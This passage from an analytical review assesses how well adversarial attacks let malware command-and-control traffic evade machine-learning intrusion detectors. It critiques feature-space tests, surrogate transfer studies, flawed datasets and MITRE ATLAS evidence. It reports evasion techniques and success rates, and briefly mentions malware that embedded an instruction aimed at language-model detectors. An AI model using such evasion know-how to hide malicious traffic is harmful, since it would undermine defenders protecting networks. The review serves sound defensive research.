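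When the feature could be raised but not lowered, the share of flows the detector missed fell from 58.8% to 35.5%. Some flows needed a lower value to evade detection, which a relay could not have produced. Those flows kept their original value, and the detector still caught nearly all of them.

Up to this point Novo and Morla had changed only feature values. In the last step they edited the recorded packets to give the feature the value the attack called for, then reran the measurement program on the edited packets. The share the detector missed fell to 26.1%, a loss of more than a quarter of the successes, even though the edit targeted one feature and was about as simple as such a change can be. They think the edit probably also shifted other features, which a feature-space test would have left unchanged.

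A missed share of 26.1% is still almost ten times the original 2.7%, and it may understate what a determined attacker could do. Allowing features only to increase lowered the missed share by 23 percentage points when the attack changed a single feature, but by less than three points when it could change 27. If an attacker could raise many features together, this restriction would protect the detector very little. However, the 83.7% in the table treats the 27 features as independent, and several of them count overlapping things. Novo and Morla left the packet-level version of these larger attacks to future work, so the paper doesn't show how much of the 83.7% would remain in working traffic.

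The cap on the size of each change also matters. When the experimenters raised the single feature without consulting the detector, the share of malware traffic it missed ranged from 4.9% for a modest increase to 91.9% for an extreme one. The extreme increase might make the malware contact its server less often, and a real attacker would be limited by that drawback rather than by the experimenters' cap. Feature-space tests usually overestimate evasion because they allow changes that real traffic could not contain, but they can also underestimate it by excluding large changes that real traffic could contain.

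#### How far the 26.1% carries over

The detector also raised far too many false alarms for practical use. In the earlier example network, its false positive rate of 7.3% would mean about 7,500 false alarms for each real one. At a threshold strict enough for use, it would miss more malicious flows, whether altered or not. The 7.3% may be somewhat too high, because the "normal" flows were those in malware recordings whose certificates were not on the list, and some of them could have been C2 traffic.

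Two malware families, TrickBot and PandaZeuS, account for 86% of the malicious flows. Novo and Morla split the flows into training and test sets at random, so flows from the same infection could end up in both, making detection easier than it would be for a new family. The effect on evasion is harder to predict.

The rates are also per flow, while malware often opens many connections. If each altered flow had an independent 26.1% chance of passing, three flows would all pass less than 2% of the time, and a defender needs only one alarm. But flows from the same malware resemble each other, so they are likely to pass or fail together. For infections that produce three flows, the share that would go unnoticed could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to 26.1%.

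Editing stored packets shows that a sequence of packets can produce the altered features, which a feature-space test does not. It does not show that the malware would still have worked, because some of the recordings were years old, no infected machine sent the altered traffic, and no server answered it. It is reasonable to assume that the malware would tolerate the change, since a relay does not alter the content of the messages.

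Novo and Morla describe a 2018 experiment in which Rigaki and Garcia rewrote an actual open-source malware program so that its traffic followed the output of a generative model and got past an intrusion detection system. This is better evidence that altered C2 traffic can work. But the results can't be compared directly, because Rigaki and Garcia changed the malware itself, which Novo and Morla assumed an operator would be unwilling or unable to do, and the detector examined groups of connections instead of single flows.

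### What recent success rates measure

Several studies from 2026 still alter features directly, and the researchers acknowledge this. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, let their attack change every feature and describe the result as "model-space vulnerability". Their data come closest to C2 traffic because they include two botnet families, Mirai and BASHLITE. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that an attacker could plausibly make changes of the size they tested, but concede among their limitations that the attacks result in "broken network packet samples".

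Other researchers place some limits on how features can change. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, rule out negative values and fractional packet counts, keep the protocol fixed, and do not let a flow retransmit more bytes than it contains. Li changes only the features that the sender directly controls, and calls this condition "necessary but not sufficient" for realistic traffic. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) allows totals that depend on altered features to be recalculated, which removes some contradictions, but does not claim that editing real packets could produce every altered flow.

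| Study | Limits on the changes | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nassiri and colleagues | Size and observed range | 64.7% at the largest change, for a decision-tree model on botnet data | Correctly classified flows whose verdict changed |
| Raj and colleagues | Size | Accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8%, for a decision-tree model | Correct labels across 12 classes, including benign |
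| Atif and Ali | Basic plausibility rules | Up to 55% missed by a decision-tree model | Malicious flows classified as benign |
| Li | Only features under the sender's direct control | 39% to 78%, averaged over language models, by dataset | Malicious flows given a wrong label |

Only Atif and Ali's figure is an attack success rate in the sense used so far. Li's tests also count a flow as a success for the attacker if the model mistakes one kind of attack for another, which would still raise an alarm in practice. Raj and colleagues' figure is even harder to interpret. About 26.9% of their test flows were benign, so a model that labelled every flow benign would have scored almost exactly the accuracy they report. A model that confused the attacks with each other but labelled none of them benign could have scored the same.

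Part of an attack's high success rate may come from changing the features at all, rather than from how the attack chooses the changes. Nassiri and colleagues repeated their test with random changes of the same maximum size. In one case, the attack reversed 64.7% of the verdicts and random changes reversed 26%. For another model and dataset, the attack beat random changes by less than one percentage point. In Li's similar comparison for one language model, the attack succeeded 60.7% of the time on one dataset and random changes succeeded 45.2% of the time. If random changes do nearly as well as the attack, the model probably performs poorly on any flow unlike its training data. This is a real defect, but an attacker may be unable to exploit it with real packets, because random changes ignore the links between features.

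Enforcing even one rule of real traffic can noticeably lower the success rate. When Li rounded altered packet counts and similar features to whole numbers on one dataset, the success rate fell by 22% to 26% for larger changes and by 3.6% for a smaller one. Rounding is about the mildest constraint that real traffic must meet. Novo and Morla's attack lost a similar proportion of its successes in the last step, but these two results do not justify reducing all feature-space rates by a standard amount, because the loss depends on how the features are related and how far the attack has to change them.

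Atif and Ali's results have errors in both directions, so they are not "an upper bound on adversarial robustness", as the paper describes them, or a lower bound. The paper's reason for calling them an upper bound is that a real attacker may be unable to make some of the changes. But impossible changes make a model look easier to evade than it is, so its real robustness would be at least as high as the test suggests, which would make the result a lower bound. Another limitation the paper mentions does support an upper bound, because the method moves every malicious flow towards the same average benign flow, and a better-aimed attack might succeed more often.

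In the most extreme setting Atif and Ali tested, every malicious flow became the average benign flow, except for a few features they held fixed. The decision-tree model classified this average as benign, but RoBERTa, a language model that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of real benign flows, classified it as malicious. A plausible explanation is that an average of many benign flows need not resemble any of them. Atif and Ali exclude the setting from their conclusions because it amounts to a single test case repeated 15,000 times.

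Feature-space tests are more useful for finding out what a model relies on than for ranking models by attack success rate. If a small change to one feature reverses many verdicts, as in Novo and Morla's experiment, developers can ask whether an operator controls that feature. Raj and colleagues use their results to rank models, recommending a neural network over decision trees in practice because the network kept 95.5% accuracy under the smallest change while the trees fell to 26.8%. But their features include a number that only identifies each flow, and changing it doesn't correspond to any change in the traffic. A model that relied on this number would do badly in their test without being easier for an attacker to evade. A model that relied on byte counts might do better in the test but worse against a real operator.

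## Experiments on transfer from a surrogate to a different detector

Novo and Morla's attacker could read the detector's weights, whereas an outsider attacking a commercial product depends on transfer from a surrogate. In the experiments below, success against the target model ranged from 0.4% to 100%. In several of them, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same dataset, an advantage few outsiders would have.

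### Three conditions that favour transfer

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS*, name three conditions that make transfer more likely: the two models use the same input features and give them similar importance, they are of a similar type, and they learned from similar data.

Shared features matter because changing something the target does not measure cannot change its score. The type of model matters because it determines how the score responds to a change. A decision tree compares features with fixed thresholds, such as a certain number of bytes in a flow, so its output jumps when a feature crosses one, whereas a neural network's score changes gradually. The training data determine which malware traits a model relies on. Two networks with the same architecture may rely on quite different strings if one was trained on old banking malware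 and the other on recent spyware.

An attacker meets the first condition almost automatically when the detector reads HTTP request headers, since surrogate and target both start from the text of the request. The main things the vendor can keep secret are the training data and the exact design. With a flow-based detector, the attacker also has to guess which of many possible measurements the developers chose to compute.

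Ennaji and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely meet all three conditions, since companies select their own features and train on private data. They review seven earlier transfer studies and raise a similar objection to each. In two of these studies, by Roshan and Zafar and by Adeke and colleagues, the surrogate and the target had the same training data.

### The Transferability Feasibility Score

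To measure how much an experiment depends on such similarities, Ennaji and colleagues propose a Transferability Feasibility Score, a weighted sum of three terms:

TFS = α·f + β·A + γ·D

Here f is the overlap in features, A the similarity of the models, D the similarity of the training data, and α, β and γ are weights that add up to 1.

The feature term, f, is the number of features that both models use divided by the number that at least one of them uses. If the surrogate has 40 features and the target has 60, with 20 in common, there are 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 distinct features, and f = 20/80 = 0.25.

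The other two terms are

A = 1 − ‖P_s − P_t‖ / ‖P_t‖ and D = 1 / (1 + W)

P_s and P_t list the settings that define the surrogate and the target, such as the number of layers, and the double bars denote a vector's length. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of training data, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. If the two sets are identical, W = 0 and D = 1.

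The score makes most sense as a measure of how much help the experimenters gave the attacker. Its weights come from a regression on observed attack success rates, so a high score should go with a successful attack. But Ennaji and colleagues take a score near 1 as a sign of "limited real-world applicability", because an outsider would seldom have a surrogate so similar to the target detector.

The formula leaves out part of the first condition because it doesn't measure how the models weight features. In the earlier toy example, f would be 1, yet input Q fooled only the surrogate because the two models weighted the same features differently. The model term doesn't capture this difference because it compares settings that developers choose before training, so two networks with the same settings get A = 1 whatever they have learned.

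#### What one reproduced attack can support

Ennaji and colleagues tested the score on one attack, which they reproduced from a study by Debicha and colleagues. The surrogate was a neural network and the target was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. That study also used CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic that is closer to C2, but Ennaji and colleagues kept only CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a general intrusion dataset. The malicious flows in their results are denial-of-service floods.

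The attack reduced the target's detection rate for the floods to zero. Accuracy fell only from 0.99 to 0.87 because, going by the reported figures, almost nine in ten test flows were benign. The score for this experiment was 0.52, which Ennaji and colleagues call a medium level of feasibility. As a prediction of the success rate, that score is poor, because every malicious flow got past the target.

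The terms used to calculate the 0.52 are also doubtful. The feature overlap is given as 1.0, although the surrogate took four inputs and the target six. If all four are among the six, the formula gives 0.67. The formula counts features, so the two extra ones lower the overlap even though they are rates derived from the other measurements and arguably add no information. The model term is −0.61, on a scale that supposedly runs from 0 to 1. It compares the settings of a forest with those of a neural network, but the number of trees and the number of neurons have no common unit.

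One case also cannot determine three weights. The reported terms are 1.0, −0.61 and 0.61. Weights of 0.70, 0.30 and 0 give a score of 0.52, and so do weights of 0.39, 0.20 and 0.41. The first set gives the training data no weight, while the second gives them the most.

The paper's abstract claims a high correlation between the score and actual success rates, which would take several attacks to establish. Ennaji and colleagues justify using one representative attack by arguing that the others rest on the same assumptions. This is a fair reason to expect their criticism to apply to the other attacks, but it doesn't show that the score rises and falls with success. The three conditions are a useful checklist for reading transfer experiments, but the score has not yet been shown to predict success.

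### One surrogate and fifteen detectors

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reports a much larger test. Alatawi used eight attack methods to alter malicious flows against one neural-network surrogate, then tested the altered flows on fifteen detectors, including the surrogate. Alatawi trained all fifteen on the same five million flows, described by the same features. The experiment therefore fully meets two of the three conditions and varies only the type of model. Alatawi acknowledges that it is also a feature-space test.

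The paper gives the average attack success rate before any defence as 0.41 in the abstract and conclusion, but as 0.56 in the results sections. The detection rates that Alatawi reports for each detector support the higher figure. The robustness test mixed 230,879 unaltered malicious flows with 205,224 altered ones. The random forest detected 97% of the unaltered flows (about 224,000) and 65% of the mixture (about 283,500). It therefore caught about 59,500 altered flows, or 29%, and missed 71%. The same calculation for all fifteen detectors gives an average miss rate of 56%. Without the surrogate, whose errors don't measure transfer, the average is about 54%.

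| Detector | Unaltered malicious flows missed | Altered malicious flows missed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (many decision trees) | 2% | 25% |
| Multilayer perceptron (neural network) | 9% | 32% |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 3% | 52% |
| Single decision tree | 3% | 62% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 3% | 71% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 57% | 72% |
| The surrogate (neural network) | 8% | 82% |

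Alatawi measures the damage as the drop in detection rate from the unaltered flows to the mixture, which ranges from 6 to 36 percentage points. This measure understates the effect of the alterations, because more than half of the mixture is unaltered. It also makes weak detectors look robust. For example, linear discriminant analysis, a simple statistical method, lost only 7 points, but it had missed 57% of the malicious flows before any were altered.

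Miss rates on the altered flows still vary widely among the good detectors. LightGBM and the random forest both use decision trees, were trained on the same data and missed almost none of the unaltered flows, yet one missed 25% of the altered flows and the other 71%. The average of 54% is therefore a poor guide to how any particular product would perform, even one trained on the same data.

The result also depends on the attack. Three of the eight methods had median success rates between 82% and 88% across the detectors, two averaged 53% and 47%, and the other three generally did worse. An attacker would not choose a method at random, and the overall average understates what the best methods achieved under these favourable conditions.

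Very little of this traffic resembles C2. Seven categories, including flooding, password guessing and scanning, account for 92% of the malicious flows in Alatawi's data. Bot traffic, probably the closest category to C2, accounts for 1.5%. The average would therefore hardly have changed whether every altered bot flow evaded every detector or none evaded any.

### Does the type of model matter?

Ennaji and colleagues say that transfer is unlikely between, for example, a neural network and a decision tree. In Alatawi's results, however, the single decision tree missed about twice as many altered flows as the multilayer perceptron, although the perceptron is the detector most like the surrogate.

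An earlier experiment by Sheatsley and colleagues fits the condition better. Its altered flows fooled other neural networks 79% of the time and a decision tree 16.6% of the time, according to *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024).

*Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026) reports even larger differences, for traffic from machines that probe a network for open services. Evasion strategies developed against XGBoost worked on a convolutional neural network 96.8% to 99.8% of the time. A strategy developed against the convolutional network worked on XGBoost 65.0% of the time, and one developed against a multilayer perceptron worked on XGBoost 0.4% of the time. Each figure comes from 25 runs of a single trained strategy, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 0.4% and 65% is unlikely to be due to chance.

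These results are hard to explain by any measure of similarity. Feature overlap and the distance between datasets cannot explain why transfer works better in one direction, because both are the same whichever model serves as the surrogate. In one of the tests that reached 99.8%, the attacker saw only the 20 features that mattered most to the detector at hand, and the two detectors' lists shared six features, an overlap f of 6/34, or 0.18.

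Li compared three very different types of surrogate on the same language-model detectors and found that the choice made little difference. Across eight combinations of detector and dataset, flows altered using a simple linear surrogate succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and those altered using XGBoost succeeded 50.1% of the time.

Part of the explanation may be that some detectors are fragile in general. Because a decision tree's output jumps at thresholds, many kinds of change to the input can cause errors, including changes designed for another model. In Li's comparison of the attack with random changes, described earlier, random changes accounted for most of the attack's effect on one dataset. Without such a comparison, the target's general fragility in a transfer experiment looks like evidence that the two models share weaknesses. A vendor therefore can't rely on an unusual design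 for protection, and an attacker can't assume that a surrogate of the right type will be enough.

### Encrypted DNS traffic

Of the transfer experiments described here, the closest to C2 involves encrypted DNS traffic. DNS translates names such as www.example.org into numerical addresses. Some malware uses it for C2, either by looking up large numbers of automatically generated names until one leads to the operator's server, or by hiding messages in the lookups. When the lookups are encrypted, a detector has to rely on packet sizes and counts. In *Evaluating White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Encrypted DGA and DNS Tunneling Detection*, Elizalde, AlSabeh and colleagues altered the features of such traffic against a neural-network surrogate, then tested the altered features on a random forest of five trees.

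Up to 80% of the altered flows evaded the forest when the attack tried to disguise malicious lookups as ordinary web traffic, but success levelled off at 30% to 35% when it tried to disguise them as harmless encrypted DNS. The lower figure may be more relevant in practice, because a defender can often recognise a connection to a public DNS service by its address and would have reason to distrust a detector that classified it as web browsing.

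The forest and the surrogate used the same 16 features and the same training data, so this experiment also meets two of the three conditions in full. None of the altered flows was realistic, because each broke at least one of the arithmetic rules that real flows obey. They most often broke the simplest rule, which is that the client's packets and the server's packets must add up to 16, the number of packets the detector examines per flow.

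Elizalde and colleagues then restricted the attack to patterns that a second network had learned from real flows. With the stronger of their two attack methods, success against the surrogate fell from 92.3% to 52.5% for attacks meant to resemble harmless DNS, and from 99.9% to 20.7% for those meant to resemble web traffic. Each altered flow still broke more than three rules on average. Success in working traffic could be even lower, and Elizalde and colleagues leave converting features into packets to future work.

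### How flawed datasets inflate transfer

Companies rarely release real traffic because of privacy concerns, so most researchers use public datasets from testbeds, which are small networks where scripts simulate users and attackers. A model trained on such data can learn artifacts of the testbed that perfectly separate benign from malicious traffic but have nothing to do with malicious behavior. If the surrogate and the target learn the same artifact, malicious traffic altered to remove it evades both. The experiment then records a transfer that would not occur against a detector trained on different data.

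Flood and colleagues demonstrated this on UNSW-NB15, the dataset behind Sheatsley's figures of 79% and 16.6%. In that dataset, two features with no apparent connection to how the attacks work separate malicious from benign flows with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues changed these features in the malicious flows to match the benign ones, without access to any model's weights, and fooled every model they tested, including the decision tree, 100% of the time. They concluded that one cannot meaningfully compare attacks on this dataset. Sheatsley's experiment therefore gives weaker support to the condition about model type.

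An audit of seven popular datasets, including UNSW-NB15, found questionable design in all of them. In CIC-IDS-2017, for example, every denial-of-service attack targets the same web page, so the replies are nearly identical in size. A random forest with three features performed as well on these attacks as a published neural network with a hundred. Several datasets contain many near-duplicate flows, so a random split puts near-copies of the same flow in both the training and test data. Of 38 papers that relied on these datasets, only a few showed any sign that the researchers had looked at the raw traffic.

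All four sources of Alatawi's data are among the seven. In *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues converted UNSW-NB15, BoT-IoT, ToN-IoT and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to a common set of 12 features and merged them. The common format makes the datasets comparable, and it happens to omit one of the two features that revealed the labels in UNSW-NB15. But merging creates a new shortcut, because the proportion of attacks differs so much between the sources that a detector can use a flow's source to help predict its label.

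| Source | Flows after conversion | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | 600,100 | 97.7% |
| ToN-IoT | 1,379,274 | 80.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 8,392,401 | 12.1% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1,623,118 | 4.5% |

A detector that could only tell which testbed a flow came from, and that flagged everything from BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, would detect 61% of all attacks in the full merged dataset with a false positive rate of 3%, without having learned anything about attacks. The 12 features include IP addresses, which would make the testbeds easy to tell apart unless a researcher removes them first. Real detectors probably learn a mixture of such shortcuts and actual signs of attack. To the extent that Alatawi's fifteen detectors share the shortcuts, their errors will overlap more than those of an outsider's surrogate and a vendor's product.

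The only dataset Ennaji and colleagues used, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, also has flaws. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a survey, lists labelling errors and an unrealistic separation in time between attacks and normal traffic, and links such flaws to poor performance on operational networks. Ennaji and colleagues did remove the timestamps, which are the most obvious shortcut for telling attacks from normal traffic.

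Wrong labels distort evasion results more directly. In *SoK: Where Do Flow Labels Come From?*, Huang and Yang (2026) audited 14 benchmark entries for encrypted traffic and found that the creators of six had copied the label of a whole recording session onto every flow in it. In a recording of an infected machine, this practice would label a routine software update as malicious. If an experimenter alters that flow and the detector passes it, the experiment counts an evasion even though no malicious message got through.

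For the public benchmarks with copied labels, Huang and Yang calculate the highest balanced accuracy possible for a classifier restricted to measurements such as packet sizes and timing. This limit ranges from 0.56 to 0.76 across the benchmarks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for each class. Much higher reported accuracy would suggest that a model is using other information. For example, USTC-TFC2016, a collection of malware and ordinary traffic, still contains the machines' hardware addresses, which a model could use.

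*When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) reports duplicate samples that appear as benign in one place and as an attack in another. For two intrusion datasets, the estimated false positive rate was so high that the paper describes their suitability for tuning a realistic detector as doubtful.

Flawed data can also make evasion look harder than it is. Suppose a detector relies on an address that all attacks in the testbed share, and the experimenters don't allow changes to addresses. The detector will look robust, although a real operator could use another server. Alatawi's and Elizalde's attacks were not limited to what a sender controls, however, so the greater risk is that their results overstate how well evasion works.

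### Packet-level and query-based attacks

Experiments better approximate an outsider's position when the detectors differ in features, training data and preprocessing. Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues ran such tests in *DeepRed* (WOOT workshop on offensive security, 2025). They changed actual packets and reduced detection rates by up to 20%.

An attacker can also adjust the traffic based on the target detector's own verdicts, which does not require a surrogate similar to the target. At the 2026 NDSS security conference, Liu, Zhao and colleagues reported a success rate above 96.65% against six detection methods in 80 scenarios, using hard-label access, in which the attacker sees only the detector's verdicts and not its scores.

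Success rates of this kind don't reflect how long the attempts take or how likely they are to be noticed. An attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts may need many tries to find an alteration that works. If the malware contacts its operator once an hour, 500 tries take about three weeks. The operator could speed this up, but an unusual number of similar connections is itself suspicious. Ennaji and colleagues list the traces that repeated queries leave, such as clusters of related requests in the logs, rate-limit alerts, and patterns that defenders know from earlier attacks.

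If each blocked attempt has a 1% chance of prompting an analyst to investigate, the chance that none of 500 blocked attempts prompts an investigation is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. The attacker may also mistake a detection for a success, because some detectors raise an alarm without blocking anything.

An attacker who relies on a surrogate instead first encounters the real detector during the attack itself, so the transfer rate determines how many alarms the attack is likely to cause. If a quarter of the altered inputs transfer and the attempts are independent, the attacker can expect three failures before the first success. At 0.4%, the lowest rate in the port-scan experiments, the attacker can expect about 250 failures.

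## What is known about detectors in use and real attackers

The transfer experiments all took place in laboratories, and there is little evidence from outside them. As of July 2026, MITRE rated transfer from a surrogate model as a technique that researchers had demonstrated, but not as one that attackers had used in a real incident (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). Attackers in the documented cases relied on simpler disguises. However, a successful evasion leaves little trace, so attackers may have used surrogate models without anyone documenting it.

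### Four meanings of "real-world"

Papers use "real-world" to describe evasion tests against four kinds of target, and success against one kind does not establish success against another.

| Target | What a successful evasion shows | Evidence for C2 traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Research model trained on public data | This type of model has weaknesses | Novo and Morla's encrypted flows; Elizalde and colleagues' encrypted DNS |
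| Copy of a production model | A vendor's design and data can leave such weaknesses | The 2020 exercise, on the more likely reading |
| Production model tested alone | The classifier in service makes exploitable errors | The 2020 exercise, on the less likely reading |
| Complete product on a live network | The malware can communicate without causing an alarm | None from these experiments |

Unit 42's 40 altered headers may also have gone to a production model, but Unit 42 did not design them to evade it.

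Attack success rates can change a good deal when researchers move from their own models to live services. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, recent studies of image classifiers reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. The paper tested such attacks on commercial cloud services, found them less effective, and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the earlier studies. Although the finding concerns image classifiers, it is a reason for caution about the similarly high rates that Liu and colleagues reported against traffic detectors.

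"Real-world" can also refer to the attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known cases, mostly from ATLAS, and finds some in which the attack would not have achieved anything a real attacker wants. In others, academics attacked production systems without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. This doubt about motive might apply to the Berkeley group's attack on translation websites, since few criminals profit from a mistranslation. It hardly applies to C2 traffic, because every operator benefits from going unnoticed.

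MITRE's case labels don't fully separate researchers from criminals. One case it labels an "incident" rather than an "exercise" is a security researcher's discovery that Clearview AI had left its source code exposed.

### What surrounds a classifier

A deployed classifier is one stage of a longer process, which Gardiner and Nagaraja describe in a general model. A monitor at the edge of the network collects the traffic, often discarding packet contents or keeping only a sample to save storage. Many systems then filter out the easy cases with simple signatures or lists of addresses known to be harmless or malicious. The classifier, which may consist of several models in sequence, receives the remaining traffic. Some systems then send administrators an alert identifying the machine to investigate.

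Altering a request header to lower the classifier's score does not change which server the malware contacts. If that server is on a list of malicious addresses, the connection will still raise an alarm. Certificate checks can do the same for encrypted traffic. A defender with the public certificate list that Novo and Morla used for labelling could have caught all their C2 flows, including those that evaded the neural network. But such lists contain only servers already identified as malicious, and a malware operator can set up a new server.

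Endpoint monitoring examines a machine's programs and files instead of its traffic, so it may detect malware whose traffic looks harmless. Unit 42 lists the company's firewall and three other products as protection against one attack framework, which suggests the company does not expect its C2 classifier to stop every attack on its own.

An invented example shows how much the other layers can help. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of intrusions when the traffic is unaltered and 90% when it is altered. Suppose also that address lists miss 60% of intrusions, that endpoint monitoring misses 50%, and that the three fail independently. The share of intrusions that nobody detects is then

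- 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3% with unaltered traffic
- 0.90 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27% with altered traffic

The defender still detects 73% of intrusions with altered traffic, so intrusions are usually caught even when the classifier misses the traffic. But altering the traffic makes an intrusion 90 times as likely to go undetected.

Assuming that the layers fail independently is also optimistic. A careful operator may use a new server and new malware together, so the address list and the endpoint monitor tend to miss the same intrusions. In the example, the undetected share could then be as high as 50%. Analysts who examine only the machines that the classifier has flagged are not an independent layer either.

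Malware can also hide in traffic that the filters before the classifier treat as harmless. In 2025, Microsoft's incident responders investigated a system where an intruder had been present for several months. According to MITRE ATLAS, the malware, SesameOp, received its commands and returned encrypted results through an OpenAI API. The address belonged to a legitimate company, so a reputation check would have had no basis for flagging it. An organisation that used OpenAI's services might even have put the address on its allowlist, and a classifier placed after that list would then never have received the traffic.

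The investigators discovered SesameOp while examining compromised software tools on the machine. The case shows that C2 traffic can go unnoticed for months and that evidence on the machine can still expose the intrusion. MITRE does not report which traffic detectors the victim had, so it is unknown whether the malware evaded a neural network.

### Kaspersky's test on malicious files

An experiment by the antivirus company Kaspersky, which MITRE dates to June 2021, provides much of the information missing from the account of the C2 exercise. The experiment used program files rather than traffic, but Kaspersky kept the surrogate separate from the target and reported success rates.

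Kaspersky's researchers trained a neural network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. At a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 100,000 benign files, the network detected about 60% of the malware in their test collection. With full access to the network, they could alter about 89% of the malicious files so that it no longer detected them.

They then trained surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers on files outside the original training set. Alterations developed on the surrogates worked about as well against the original network, and sometimes better, although the search took more steps. This is stronger evidence of transfer than most of the traffic experiments provide, because the surrogates and the original network shared no training data.

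The attackers still had considerable advantages. They knew which features the network used, and they could label their training files by scanning them with the product or using the original network's verdicts. The surrogates were neural networks, like the target. An outsider trying to get traffic past another organisation's gateway would have fewer chances to collect labels, though one who bought the same product could test it in private.

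Kaspersky describes the alterations as changes to features, limited to values that adding material to a file could plausibly produce. It does not mention running any of the altered files. The 89% therefore comes from a feature-space test, and the rate for working malware could be lower.

This case is another reason to doubt MITRE's target entry for the 2020 exercise. MITRE lists the target of the file experiment as "Kaspersky's Antimalware ML Model". Kaspersky mentions attacking its product models in its introduction, but according to its description of the experiment, the researchers built a network "similar to our product model".

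#### What evasion would do to the complete product

Kaspersky says that confusing one model would not by itself get malware past its products, which also use other models, detection rules, observations of running programs and human analysts. By its figures, the network at the chosen threshold detected about 60% of the malware that the complete product detected, so the other layers must have caught at least the remaining 40% or so without it.

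If the alterations evade the network for 89% of the remaining 60 files, it misses about 53 that it used to detect. The complete product would then catch between about 47 of the 100 files, if no other layer detects any of those 53, and all 100, if other layers detect every one. This range assumes that the alterations do not affect the other layers. Kaspersky did not report a test of the altered files against the complete product, so the true figure could lie anywhere in the range.

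Another case from MITRE ATLAS shows that additional layers of defense do not always stop an attack. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight found one standard alteration that got malicious files past Cylance's commercial antivirus software. Kaspersky looked for a similar universal alteration against its own network, and the simplest version removed only 17% of detections. How much the other layers protect customers depends on the product, and cannot be judged from a vendor's general description of them.

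### What documented attackers did

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known argument that criminals do not use the methods of the research literature. Computing a gradient shows an attacker which small changes lower a model's score fastest. Drawing on three real-world case studies and a review of recent conference papers, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against more elaborate attacks. Some of their case material is a set of 100 phishing pages that they call "evasive", which concerns websites rather than C2 traffic.

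PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of ATLAS records, describes a case that may involve the same pages. The detection system combined several image models, each used to detect a different sign of phishing. The phishers had altered company logos by hand, which let their pages evade the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands. Other parts of the system still flagged the pages.

MITRE's ratings from July 2026 provide a broader check of the argument, and they fit it well. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

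| Technique | MITRE's rating |
|---|---|
| Evading an AI model by any means | Realized |
| Altering inputs by hand, with trial and error | Realized |
| Computing alterations with full access to the target | Demonstrated |
| Computing alterations by querying the target | Demonstrated |
| Training a surrogate model | Demonstrated |
| Transferring alterations from a surrogate | Demonstrated |

These ratings cover AI systems of every kind, so the absence of a real incident is not specific to traffic detectors. The ratings are also fairly current, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. The contributors they thank include CrowdStrike and Fortinet, security vendors well placed to notice such an attack. But they also describe a major expansion of ATLAS's coverage of language models and AI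 agents, so recent updates may have covered older kinds of detector less thoroughly.

Two more cases from 2025 show malware authors adapting to AI with methods that don't require a surrogate copy of the defender's model. Check Point Research found a malware prototype containing a written instruction apparently meant for detectors based on language models. The instruction did not fool any of the models the researchers tested. Ukrainian authorities reported that LAMEHUG, malware attributed to the Russian state-backed group APT28, had a language model write its commands during the attack. According to MITRE ATLAS, commands generated this way may be harder to detect.

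#### Gradients and surrogates are separate matters

An attacker can use a surrogate without computing gradients, so evidence about whether attackers compute gradients does not settle whether they use surrogates, or vice versa. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of files, points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. The attacker could run that search on either a surrogate or the target. The team in the 2020 exercise seems to have worked by trial and error too, since MITRE's account mentions queries and adjustments but no gradients.

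An attacker who can't see a deployed model's gradients can train a surrogate and use its gradients instead. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) overlooks this when it calls gradient-based attacks impractical because outsiders can't see the deployed model's gradients. The paper argues more convincingly that intrusion detectors are not built for outsiders to query and that the links between traffic features limit what an attacker can change. It considers the most practical attack to be blind alteration of traffic, which requires neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

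The paper also states, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and others, that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) also cites Apruzzese and colleagues as being unable to identify such an attacker, so the two papers are not independent evidence on this point.

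Attackers appear able to copy models. MITRE rates the extraction of a model through repeated queries as "realized", and describes commercial resellers of access to AI services whose accounts can support large-scale copying. But AI services answer queries from any paying customer, whereas each probe of a traffic detector risks an alarm, so the rating does not show that anyone has copied a C2 detector.

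#### What practitioners can tell us

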